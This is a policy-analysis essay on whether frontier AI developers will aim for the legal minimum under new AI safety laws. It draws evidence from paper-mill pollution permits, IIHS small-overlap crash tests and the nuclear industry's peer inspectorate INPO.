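# Do AI companies aim for the legal minimum? How far the evidence from regulated industries applies to frontier AI

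## The claim that firms aim for the legal minimum, and how to test it on AI

Safety and environmental law works largely by setting minimums. A permit caps what a factory may discharge, a crash standard limits the forces on a test dummy, and a banking rule sets the least capital a bank must hold. Firms can be punished for falling short of these minimums, but the rules don't specify how much safety would be wise, and regulators usually hope firms will do more than the rules require. Firms in some industries do, but researchers have found firms in others treating the minimum as the goal. The few companies that build the most capable AI models have only recently come under such laws, and the question is whether they will aim for the minimum too.

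The floor is the minimum that a law or binding standard requires. A cap on pollution counts as a floor because it sets a minimum level of cleanliness. Floor-targeting means aiming for the floor, either by stopping effort once it is reached or by cutting back to it. Over-compliance means performing better than the floor requires. The two can be hard to tell apart because most of what a firm controls also varies by chance. Suppose a mill may discharge 100 units a month, and its discharge varies around its average with a standard deviation of 5. If the managers aim for an average of 100, they breach the permit about half the time. If they aim for 90, they breach it in roughly one month in 44. The ten-unit gap is a safety margin, the distance a firm keeps from a limit so that chance variation rarely puts it in breach. A mill that aims for 90 only to keep this margin is still floor-targeting,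 even though its average discharge is 10 percent below the limit.

The legal minimum for AI is new. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 place duties on frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models (each law sets its own threshold). The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, who can show that they meet it by following a voluntary Code of Practice. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compared nine laws, bills and codes as they stood in June 2026. All nine included the same four duties: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Few of the rules specify how safe the result must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that existing regulation contains few substantive standards and that companies must generally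 just have safety and security policies of some kind.

### Stopping, falling back and gaming

"Doing the minimum" can describe three behaviours, and they leave different traces.

A firm aims for the legal minimum if it improves only enough to meet it. When firms do this, their scores cluster just above the minimum, more tightly than we would expect given the differences in their equipment or skill. The evidence is much stronger if the regulator later changes the minimum and the cluster moves with it.

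A firm falls back to the legal minimum if it exceeded that minimum before the law took effect and then lowered its practice to that level. To detect the decline, an observer must know how the same firm performed before the law.

A firm games a rule when it puts its effort into the proxy, which is what the rule measures in place of what lawmakers want, and neglects the rest. The firm may score far above the legal minimum, so results may not cluster near it. The sign of gaming is that results improve on what the rule measures but stay flat or get worse on closely related things it leaves out. Gaming ranges from honest teaching to the test to outright fraud.

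These behaviours call for different verdicts on the law. If firms below the legal minimum rose to it and stopped, the law may have done what its drafters wanted, and any complaint is about where they set the minimum. If firms above the minimum dropped towards it, the law did harm. If firms gamed the proxy, the official figures make conditions look better than they are.

Simple incentives can much more easily explain why a firm stops at the legal minimum than why a firm already above it falls back. Let x be a firm's level of safety, B(x) what the market pays for it and C(x) what it costs, and suppose the firm expects a penalty F whenever x is below the legal floor f. With no law, the firm picks the level x₀ at which one more unit of safety costs as much as it earns. If x₀ is below f and the penalty is large enough, the firm raises its safety to f and stops there. If x₀ is above f, the penalty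 doesn't apply and the firm stays at x₀. The law can therefore lead that firm to lower its safety only if it also changes what extra safety earns or costs, or changes people's motives.

Laboratory evidence suggests that imposing a minimum can change people's motives. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment in which a principal decided whether to impose a minimum performance on an agent, who then chose how much to do. Most agents did less when the principal imposed the minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a signal of distrust. At least one replication found mostly small effects, and individuals in a laboratory are a poor proxy for companies with legal departments. Still, the result shows that people can fall back toward a minimum even when the cost of extra effort has not changed.

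*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows, from a mathematical model alone, that regulation can reduce safety. In the simplest version of the model, a general-purpose developer brings a technology to some level of safety, and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use raises that level further. The two share revenue that grows with the final level, and each bears a cost that grows with the square of the safety it adds. As an illustration, suppose each unit of final safety brings in 4, split evenly, and a firm's cost equals the square of what it adds. With no law, each firm adds 1 unit and the product ends at 2. If a regulator requires the specialist alone to deliver at least 1.6, the developer can add nothing, because it knows the specialist must make up the whole 1.6. The developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.2, the specialist's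 drops from 3 to 0.64, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

In the same model, suitable floors on both firms can raise safety above the unregulated level. The state laws and the EU rules bind the developer, so they should not create this exact problem. More generally, though, a floor can lower effort when one party can count on another being required to do the work.

Buyers and courts can also push firms toward the legal minimum. If meeting that minimum is enough to win a contract or defeat a lawsuit, firms gain less by exceeding it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against one such arrangement, in which companies would get a broad shield from liability in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

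### Five conditions

This reasoning also suggests when to expect floor-targeting and when not to. Five circumstances matter, each for its own reason.

1. Outsiders can see whether a firm meets the floor. If they cannot, the firm has no need to climb even that far, and the likely result is performance below the floor. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point to an earlier AI rule in New York under which each company judged for itself whether the rule covered it. What followed was "widespread null compliance".

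2. Exceeding the floor costs money and earns nothing. Where customers pay for extra safety, or where it comes free with better equipment, firms will pass the floor without anyone pushing them. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that this describes frontier AI: without regulation, market incentives will probably lead developers to underinvest in safety, and a company that expects the winner to take everything may sacrifice safety to win the race.

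3. The proxy departs from the aim. If a rule measured exactly what lawmakers wanted, a firm aiming at the floor would at least deliver that much of it. AI rules lean on tests of what models can do, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how such tests go stale. Developers may design for the test, its questions may leak into training data, or the best models may all score near the top. A model that wins approval on a test in that state may have quite different abilities, and pose different risks, from those its score implies.

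4. Authorities punish breach and reward nothing above the floor. This is about the state's conduct, where the condition on cost and earnings is about the market's. A penalty with a sharp edge makes the floor the only level that matters. Authorities can soften the edge. California's pesticide regulator, one of the examples in the California Report, fines violations but also supports growers who adopt sustainable pest management.

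5. Authorities revise the floor more slowly than practice changes. A firm that expects a stricter rule next year has a reason to build above today's, because rebuilding later costs more. When the floor stands still, that reason fades, and a level that was demanding at the start becomes easy. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars only in 1968, a delay that Bommasani and colleagues think society cannot afford with AI. Quick revision has a trap of its own, however. If regulators keep raising the floor to whatever the best firm achieves, the best firm has a reason to hold back.

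The prediction changes depending on which condition is missing. Without visibility, firms should drift below the legal minimum, whereas they should rise above it if extra safety pays for itself. The condition about proxies also poses a particular problem for AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticises the EU AI Act's detailed process rules because compliance tends to become a tick-box exercise, in which a firm either took the required step or did not. Under a yes-or-no duty, every complying firm sits exactly at the legal minimum whatever its intentions, so clustering there doesn't show that firms are aiming for it. Any differences between firms will be in what their documents contain and whether their staff act on them.

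*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) presents an opposing view of minimum standards. It starts from a coordination problem: one company's safety measures do less good if its rivals adopt nothing comparable. A common minimum, with a shared way of measuring it, would ease that problem. This is a strong argument for having a minimum, and it explains why a cautious company might welcome one. It explains less well why any company would exceed the minimum, except that doing so is less of a competitive disadvantage when careless rivals are not so far behind on safety.

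### When a finding from another industry carries over

If researchers establish that firms in some industry aimed for the legal minimum, what would justify expecting the same of AI companies? Development economists have struggled with a similar question because they run trials in one country and then advise governments in another. *The Generalizability Puzzle* (Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster, Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2017) discusses a trial in which randomly chosen girls received a programme warning them about risky behaviour. The random assignment gave good grounds for thinking that the programme changed behaviour there, but it could not settle whether the programme would work elsewhere.

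Their answer is to look beyond how similar the places are. J-PAL's *The Generalizability Puzzle*, lecture slides from a research network that runs such trials, lists "What counts as a 'similar enough' new setting?" among four misguided questions. It recommends asking instead about key conditions and general lessons on how people behave. Innovations for Poverty Action (2024) turns this advice into steps, using a vaccination programme as the example. The steps are to check whether the new place has the same problem, whether the important local conditions hold there, whether the mechanism that produced the change applies there, and whether somebody can carry out the programme faithfully.

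How similar two industries look is a poor guide to whether evidence from one applies to the other. A paper mill would cut its pollution only as far as its permit requires because an inspector can measure the discharge, an extra filter costs money, no customer pays more for paper from a cleaner river, and the permit stays the same for years. Where those conditions also hold for AI, the mill is good evidence about AI companies, even though a mill and an AI laboratory have almost nothing visible in common. Conversely, two industries can both be rich, concentrated and politically well connected, yet differ in the one condition that explains how firms in the first behaved.

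Borrowing from trials requires some caution. Economists who run trials usually know that their programme caused the change, because they assigned it at random. Regulators don't assign emission limits to carmakers at random, so with industrial history we can doubt both what caused the firms' behaviour in the original industry and whether that cause operates in AI.

People who argue about AI rules already draw on other industries, though mostly to support claims other than this one. One example is the California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier and stricter AI bill. Bommasani and colleagues infer from the early internet that security flaws become very hard to remove once designers have built them in. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program got into 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines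 within a day, and the weaknesses it exposed remained after the scandal had passed. They infer from the tobacco and oil industries that companies may know of a danger and tell the public otherwise. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Based on these cases, Bommasani and colleagues recommend disclosure combined with independent checks. They also cite pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as evidence that an industry can thrive under regulation.

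Hardly any of this evidence concerns firms that stop at a legal minimum. The tobacco and oil cases show a mechanism based on private knowledge: a company holds the best evidence on the risks of its product, earns money from the product, and faces nobody who can check what it tells the public. This bears directly on whether outsiders can tell if an AI company meets the legal minimum, but hardly at all on what the company does once they can.

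Bommasani and colleagues do not suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and they note that authorities cannot confine computing within borders as they can pesticides and buildings. Some people who commented on the draft objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel firms ever were, because they publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their models and issue safety policies unprompted. This seems a fair description of how AI companies behaved before the laws arrived. It does not answer the worry that firms will fall back to the legal minimum, since only firms whose voluntary practices exceed that minimum can do so. Those practices do provide the baseline for measuring any decline.

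In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) use evidence from other industries more narrowly, and more usefully for this question. They defend management-based regulation, which lets firms decide the details of safety but requires them to write a plan for finding and reducing risks, follow it and keep records. Regulators have used this approach for toxic pollution, food processing and chemical plant security, where facilities differ too much for one set of technical rules. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI varies at least as much and changes faster. They cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food-safety planning became compulsory.

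This is a comparison of mechanisms, since the feature that makes uniform rules fail in a food factory is supposed to make them fail in AI too. Coglianese and Crum also warn that without continuing oversight, firms may simply "go through the motions" and produce plans for form's sake. If the law requires only a document, aiming for the legal minimum would look just like that. So the encouraging results from pollution and food carry over only if somebody with authority reads the plans and checks them against what the firm does. Coglianese and Crum also propose stricter requirements for AI tools with a bad record, such as more frequent monitoring or approval of the firm's plan by the regulator, which would make the penalty less all-or-nothing.

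The California Report paired company disclosure with government checks, an approach that later shaped SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

### When the law writes down what firms already do

Firms may also be at the legal minimum because lawmakers made compulsory what the firms were already doing. They would then have been at the minimum from the first day without aiming for it. This is a serious rival explanation for AI.

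It is hard to detect whether firms are aiming for the legal minimum, as a hypothetical example shows. Four firms are scored from 0 to 100 on their safety practices, and the law requires a score of at least 60.

| Firm | Score after the law | Score before, if the law wrote down existing practice | Score before, if firms fell back | Score before, if the law pulled firms up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 68 | 41 |
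| B | 61 | 61 | 74 | 52 |
| C | 61 | 60 | 71 | 47 |
| D | 63 | 63 | 82 | 58 |

An observer needs the firms' scores from before the law to tell how it changed their practice. Someone who sees only the later scores, all within three points of the legal minimum, might well conclude that the firms are aiming for it. But the same scores would result if the law had changed almost nothing, lowered the average from about 74 to about 61, or raised it from about 50.

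There is good evidence that lawmakers largely wrote existing practice into frontier AI law. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. It describes how rules and practice shaped each other between 2023 and 2025, with many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups contributing in several jurisdictions at once. At some stage, both the RAISE Act and SB 53 would have made outside evaluation of models compulsory, but legislators removed the requirement from the final versions. CSIS says such clauses are fragile because of industry opposition.

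Firms can also end up at the legal minimum because they helped to set it at the level of their existing practice. Tobacco is a precedent, and the only episode in the California Report that is directly about a legal minimum. Cigarette companies lobbied for a single line of warning on the packet instead of something stronger. CSIS cautions that a company may prefer light rules only because it wants to keep its flexibility, not because it wants to do little about safety. The motive should show in later behaviour, because a company that follows its own judgement about risk should keep changing its practice as its models change, whatever the statute requires, while one that aims for the legal minimum should change its practice only when the law does.

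Scores from before the law are harder to interpret for AI companies than in the invented table. Companies wrote their voluntary safety policies while legislators were debating, and some may have done more than they otherwise would have, to prepare for a law or to influence it. If such a company's score later fell, it would look like slipping down to the legal minimum even if the company had only returned to its ordinary habits. Unchanged scores don't rule out aiming for the minimum either, because a firm that scored 60 before and after the law might have reached 75 if the law had not set the minimum at 60.

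Better evidence will come from years when the models change while the statutes stay the same. If companies keep strengthening their practices, including in areas the laws don't cover, that will support the explanation that the laws codified what companies were already doing. If companies go no further than the laws require, that will support the claim that they aim for the legal minimum, especially where their earlier policies promised more.

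## Paper mills that polluted less than their permits allowed

Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, found that between 1990 and 2004 large American paper mills discharged on average only 38 percent of the organic waste and 31 percent of the suspended solids that their permits allowed. Organic waste uses up a river's oxygen as it rots. The mills polluted less than they were allowed to even though they meet most of the conditions under which we would expect firms to stop at the legal minimum. These figures are the strongest industrial evidence against a general rule that firms aim for that minimum. But we would expect some of the gap even from mills that aimed for the minimum, if they left a margin to avoid violations.

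### Fourteen mills in four countries

In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) asked why mills go beyond the law. They studied 14 mills that made bleached pulp with the same basic technology: seven in the US states of Washington and Georgia, four in British Columbia, and three in Australia and New Zealand. They chose three for their excellent reputations, two for their average or poor reputations, and most of the rest for their location. They conducted about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others.

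Discharges could be compared with permits for nine North American mills. Their organic waste ranged from 18 to 85 percent of the limit, with no apparent clustering at the legal minimum. The average was 38 percent, the same as in the much larger American sample, so hand-picking the mills probably did not skew the results much.

In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, the same team (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) looked for what separated the cleaner mills from the dirtier ones. They found that mills with stricter permits did not reliably discharge less, although with nine mills they could have detected only a strong link. The country a mill was in did not matter much either, even though American officials have a reputation for punishing more readily.

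Managers' attitudes mattered more. Before analysing the discharge figures, the researchers used their interviews to sort the 14 mills by management style. Mills run by "true believers", who defended environmental spending as right in itself, discharged an average of 1,288 kilograms of organic waste a day, compared with 3,607 at the four mills run by "committed compliers". The compliers took the law seriously and usually built in a safety margin, but current and imminent rules determined nearly all of their environmental agenda. They were floor-targeting in the full sense, yet an outsider comparing their discharges with their permits could have credited them with over-compliance.

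Kagan and colleagues explain the mills' conduct by three pressures, which they call licences to operate: legal pressure from regulators, economic pressure from investors and customers, and social pressure from neighbours and campaigners. Legal pressure produced the largest cuts in pollution. These came from expensive equipment, chiefly water-treatment plants and substitutes for elemental chlorine in bleaching, which mills often bought because a rule was pending or expected. The legal minimum was rising, so the condition that authorities revise it slowly did not hold. Regulation also reassured the cleaner firms that their competitors would have to spend the money too.

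Economic pressure limited how far mills went beyond their permits. Champion, an American paper company, spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, and cut chlorinated discharges far below what the federal rule eventually required. Pulp prices then fell while the mill carried much higher capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it in 1999. A Canadian mill that invested early in chlorine-free pulp lost money because customers would not pay the expected premium. Gunningham and colleagues, whose study is best known for its findings on over-compliance, conclude that most mills used legal requirements as their chief guide when customers cared more about price and quality than about pollution.

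### How a fine at one mill changed the others

American regulators rarely fined paper mills. The 251 mills in Shimshack and Ward's 2007 study broke a monthly limit roughly 600 times in 14 years and received 39 fines, half of them for $9,000 or less.

The effect of those fines is hard to measure because regulators tend to pursue the worst mills, so a simple comparison could make it look as if fines cause pollution. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) therefore used changes over time and adjusted for each mill's average record of discharges, fines and inspections, as well as for the season, the year, paper prices and local conditions. Inspectors may also visit a mill because its compliance has worsened. To isolate visits unrelated to a mill's own conduct, Shimshack and Ward used the rate at which officials were inspecting other mills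 in the state.

The data covered 217 mills. In the year after a fine, violations across the whole state fell by about two-thirds. Almost all of this effect came from mills learning that their regulator was willing to fine, and the additional effect on the fined mill was too small to detect. The effect of the regulator's reputation had faded to about 27 percent by the second year. Formal warnings and orders that carried no financial penalty had no detectable effect. The estimates rest on only 24 fines, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but a simple comparison of years with and without a recent fine gave a similar result.

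Any theory of deterrence predicts fewer violations after a fine. More surprisingly, Shimshack and Ward found that mills' average discharges fell by about 7 percent after a fine elsewhere in the state, and that most of the reduction came from mills already within their limits. Organic waste fell by 2.6 percentage points at the cleaner end of the range, where mills discharged about 17 percent of the permitted amount, and by 4.1 points near the dirtier end, where they discharged about 75 percent.

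A coincidence, such as a slump that happened to follow the fines, probably doesn't explain the drop, because the effect almost disappeared when Shimshack and Ward randomly reassigned the fines among mills. False reporting by managers who feared fines is also an unlikely explanation. Mills report their own discharges, but the employee responsible for a false report can go to prison, and the reported figures did not change noticeably when an inspector was present.

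Plants can pollute more when scrutiny is relaxed. Chakraborti, in *Effects of Water Quality Monitoring on Plant-Level Pollution*, studied 264 municipal plants in three American states. Where river monitoring had dropped by 70 percent, plants' discharges of organic waste rose by 18 to 39 percent relative to the others. But *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of manufacturing facilities under the same federal water law, found that making punishment more likely or more severe could be counterproductive where enforcement was weak.

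### Aiming for the limit from a distance

A mill that is well inside its permit still cares about fines, partly because its discharge is hard to control and it needs a safety margin. Microbes do much of the cleaning, often in outdoor basins, and they are affected by temperature, acidity and the mix of waste. Equipment also fails and people make mistakes.

Suppose a mill's monthly discharge follows a normal distribution around a mean m, which the managers choose, with standard deviation s. The legal limit is L. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than 1.96 standard deviations 2.5 percent of the time. If the managers accept a 2.5 percent chance of breach each month, they therefore set

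m = L − 1.96s

With L = 100 and s = 15, m is about 71, so even a mill that wants only to stay legal would pollute, on average, 29 percent less than its permit allows. The table gives the average a mill would choose for other amounts of variation and attitudes to risk.

| Standard deviation (limit = 100) | Average if they accept a 2.5% chance of breach | Average if they accept 1% | Average if they accept 0.1% |
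|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 88 | 85 |
| 15 | 71 | 65 | 54 |
| 20 | 61 | 53 | 38 |

The model also helps explain how Shimshack and Ward could find that mills reduced violations by about two-thirds and average discharges by about 7 percent. Suppose news of a fine leads the managers of the mill with s = 15 to cut their chance of breach by two-thirds, from 2.5 percent to 0.83 percent. They must lower their average from about 71 to about 64, a fall of 9 percent. My numbers for this mill are illustrative, but they show why a modest cut in the average can prevent most breaches, which happen only in the worst months.

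If this is why mills stay below their limits, those with more erratic discharges should stay further below. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006), in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, found that plants whose discharges varied more had lower median discharges, using monthly American data from 1991 to 1999. Shimshack and Ward's mills also responded more to fines when their own variability put them at greater risk of breaching the limit on organic waste. Their discharges of suspended solids fell too, apparently as a by-product, since the same treatment removes both. A project report on the website of the EPA, the US environmental regulator, describes a similar result from Sweden, where limits constrained paper mills even though their average discharges were already below those limits.

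Suppose better equipment cut the standard deviation of a mill's discharge from 15 to 5. Under the model, a mill that cared only about staying legal would let its average discharge rise from 71 to 90, while a mill that cared about the river would keep its average at 71.

A safety margin probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With a standard deviation of 20, a mill would average 38 only if it accepted a breach about once in 83 years, but the real mills breached a given limit in about one month in a hundred. Larger swings in discharge would narrow the discrepancy, as would occasional very bad months, which the normal distribution understates. About half of the breaches for organic waste came from mills whose median discharge was below half the limit, so a low average didn't guarantee compliance. Shimshack and Ward tried to explain why discharges rose and fell, but not why the average stayed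 so low. Some mills may have bought more treatment capacity than they needed because they expected stricter rules.

### Smells, colours and neighbours

A safety margin can't explain spending on things that the law doesn't limit. One mill told Gunningham and colleagues that it had spent $13 million on an odour-control system that the law did not require. Complaints, which had exceeded 300 a year, dropped sharply. A mill in Georgia chose to deal with the colour of its waste water, which its permit did not cover, to win local support. Pressure from neighbours explains these decisions much better than fear of a fine does.

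It may also explain why mills under the same rules behaved differently. Kagan and colleagues compared two mills in Washington State that answered to the same agencies. One stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of office workers and several environmental groups, and discharged 1,271 kilograms of organic waste a day. The other was the main employer in a small, remote town. It discharged 4,726 kilograms a day, even after the researchers adjusted for an older and dirtier process used for part of its production. The remote mill belonged to the larger company, so a shortage of money probably doesn't explain the difference. Management still mattered, since the city mill became open with activists only after its management changed.

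Neighbours and campaigners also put pressure on mills through the law and the market. In 1988, scientists found dioxins, a group of highly toxic chemicals, in shellfish near mills in British Columbia. Greenpeace campaigned, the province tightened its rules the next year, and in 1991 it ordered mills to eliminate chlorinated discharges by the end of 2002. Greenpeace also organised a boycott in Germany of paper bleached with chlorine. By 1998, the highest discharge rate among the province's mills had fallen almost tenfold. The campaign got mills to do more than the existing law required, but it also raised the legal minimum, so we can't credit the whole improvement to voluntary effort.

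The evidence for social pressure is weaker than the evidence for the safety margin. The researchers could not measure the pressure on each mill and relied largely on what people told them. Managers may have preferred to say they listened to their neighbours rather than that they feared a lawsuit. A later review, *Environmental Regulation in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (2025), concludes that community pressure had a relatively modest influence, and gives more credit to long-term targets, generous deadlines and trust between firms and regulators.

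Social pressure also seems to depend on the industry. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, based on interviews at 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, found that this pressure was generally weak and that traditional regulation was still essential. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, who also studied the mills, concluded that social norms and pressures were not enough in trucking (*When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, 2009).

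### Liability for a result and liability for a plan

A mill keeps a safety margin because it is liable for a pollution level it does not fully control. The new AI laws, by contrast, mostly require companies to publish a safety plan and follow it. Chance plays almost no part in whether a company publishes a document. In the formula, s is close to zero, so m is close to L, and the company can do exactly what the law requires with little risk of breaking it.

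Chance plays a larger part in whether an AI company follows its plan, since staff may miss a deadline or skip a test. But the uncertainty that led mills to pollute less could lead AI companies to write vaguer plans instead. A regulator sets a mill's limit, so the mill can widen its margin only by discharging less. A developer that writes its own plan can also widen its margin by promising less. For example, if it promises to test its models "regularly" instead of every three months, it is less likely to break its promise, but this doesn't make anyone safer.

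Pollution regulators had a partial remedy for vague promises. In the programmes that Kagan and colleagues studied, firms also wrote plans for reducing their emissions, but officials reviewed the plans and sometimes renegotiated them before they became binding.

A law could recreate the mills' incentive by making developers liable for a measured result, for example by requiring a model to refuse a certain share of dangerous requests in an independent test. Because scores would vary between tests, a prudent company would aim above the required share, but only if it expected a real penalty for failing. The margin would cover only what the test measured. Liability for actual catastrophes would give much poorer guidance, because an AI company may get no warning before one happens, while a mill gets twelve readings a year that show how close it is to its limit. Developers can choose to treat an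 uncertain test result as a sign of danger, but if they also set the threshold, they can shrink the margin.

### Do AI companies have neighbours?

Without a measured limit to stay under, AI companies would over-comply only if they faced something like the social pressure put on the mills. Gunningham and colleagues argue that such pressure works only if people can detect a harm and organise against it, officials are willing to listen, and somebody can hurt the company economically or legally.

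Detection is the hardest of these for AI. People living near a mill can smell it, but the public has no such direct way to notice a weak AI safeguard. Dioxin is a closer comparison because only chemists could find it. Their findings led to a campaign because the public already knew that dioxin was toxic. Outside researchers who test AI models could do the job that chemists did for dioxin, if companies give them enough access.

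AI companies are also harder to hold to account locally. A mill can't easily move, and its neighbours can delay a permit or block a waste dump. A data centre's neighbours can object to its noise or its use of water and power, but they have no special stake in whether the models running there are safe, because a catastrophe could harm people anywhere.

Customers may have more influence. Many AI companies sell to the public under their own names, which makes them more exposed to customer pressure than a producer of unbranded pulp. The mill with the lowest chlorinated discharges in the study made material for nappies, and its European customers worried about dioxin in them. But those customers were worried about a product that touched their own children. If a stranger used an AI model to cause a disaster, most of the victims would not be the company's customers, so the customers would have had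 little reason to take their business elsewhere beforehand. Public pressure is therefore more likely to improve what users notice than to reduce the risk of rare catastrophes. Communities near the mills likewise usually cared most about smell, which regulators tended to consider a minor environmental problem.

Governments can direct some of this pressure towards less visible risks. British Columbia published a scorecard of each mill's environmental performance and major violations, and managers there said the public was more demanding than the regulators. The scorecard worked because anyone could see which mills were doing badly. Safety plans that each AI company writes in its own terms are much harder to compare, so requiring companies to publish them will create less pressure unless the requirement also produces results that outsiders can compare.

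## Crash tests and nuclear plants: what happens when an industry has few firms

The largest of the paper-mill studies covered 251 mills. Only about half a dozen companies train the most capable AI models, and evidence from an industry with many firms may not apply to such a small group. Having so few companies could make them less likely to aim for the legal minimum, because their leaders know one another, the press covers each company individually, and one company's accident can damage them all. It could also make them more likely to do so, because a handful of companies can easily settle on how little to do, and a regulator may depend on them for most of its information.

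Two American industries with few firms behaved in opposite ways. Carmakers strengthened the side of the car that was hit in a well-known crash test, and some left the other side much weaker. Nuclear power companies set up a private inspectorate after a bad accident, and their plants then improved in ways that no rule required.

### The side of the car that nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a nonprofit funded by American car insurers. In 2012 it introduced the small-overlap test, in which a car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a rigid barrier with only the outer 25 percent of its front, on the driver's side. The test simulates a car clipping a tree, a pole or another vehicle. The test is hard because the barrier misses the main structure at the front of the car.

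A carmaker could legally sell a model that IIHS rated poor. But IIHS publishes its ratings and gives awards for good ones, so carmakers had a commercial reason to want the top grade. The episode is therefore evidence of how firms respond to a measured target, and only indirectly of how they respond to a legal minimum.

Carmakers responded quickly. By 2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned the top rating, "good". Manufacturers most often strengthened the occupant compartment, which may take only a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness.

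IIHS engineers then ran the same crash on the passenger's side. They chose seven small SUVs from seven brands, all rated good on the driver's side.

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side (provisional) | Did the two sides look alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Yes |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
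| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | No |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Yes |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | No |

The RAV4's structure collapsed up to 13 inches further into the occupant's space on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and its door opened. For the Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar holding the door hinges tore off. The Forester and the CX-5 also did substantially worse on the passenger's side, although engineers could see no difference between the two sides when they removed the bumper covers.

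Some of the drop in ratings isn't evidence of carmakers' motives. IIHS chose only cars that already had the top grade on the driver's side, so the passenger side could only match that grade or fall below it. The small gaps between the two sides in the Tucson and the CR-V may be ordinary variation between tests. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side of any car. These factors don't come close to explaining the 13-inch gap.

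The best evidence that carmakers were designing for the test comes from an older one, the moderate-overlap test, in which the barrier strikes 40 percent of the car's front. IIHS engineers ran it on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both would have earned a good rating. Many cars are sold worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run this test on what Americans call the passenger's side. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and nobody had been running it on that side. The RAV4 did badly there in a small-overlap crash, even though it protected its front passenger in the moderate-overlap one.

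IIHS shares some of the responsibility. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said it had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. This was sensible because a car always has a driver but often has no passenger. Mays, writing for the car site Cars.com before the 2016 tests, reported that IIHS expected equal protection on both sides once manufacturers redesigned a model. The carmakers were following IIHS's advice, and drivers were safer as a result. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the US in 2014, and a buyer who saw a good rating had no way to know that it covered only the driver's seat.

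IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first group had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*, compared with one of seven in 2016. The comparison is rough because the models differed, but the improvement is what we would expect if carmakers extended the fix to the passenger's side once IIHS rated it.

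The carmakers narrowed their effort to what IIHS measured, even though they were few and famous. IIHS had already found a simple remedy in its roof-crush test, where it chooses the side to crush at random so that manufacturers have to reinforce both. People who write safety tests for AI models could do the same by keeping developers from knowing which of several related dangers the next test will cover.

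### How nuclear plants came to inspect one another

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. One utility owned the plant, but the accident turned the public against all nuclear utilities. Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company with a nuclear plant joined. There were more than 50 such companies in the 1980s, far more than there are frontier AI developers, but few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room.

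INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team spends about two weeks watching operators work, reading maintenance records and questioning managers. It compares the plant with the industry's best practice, a higher standard than the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and sends the company a confidential report.

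At a yearly meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives each company's confidential score, so the head of a badly run utility had to sit among his peers while they saw his. The utilities also own a mutual insurer that requires INPO membership and charges more to plants with poor scores. Federal law makes all reactor operators contribute if an accident at any one plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers, so each company has money at stake in how the others run their reactors.

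Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows both the strength and the limits of this pressure. In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to a chronology by TMIA, a local watchdog group. A year later they found performance still declining, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, called Peach Bottom ["an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation"](TMIA).

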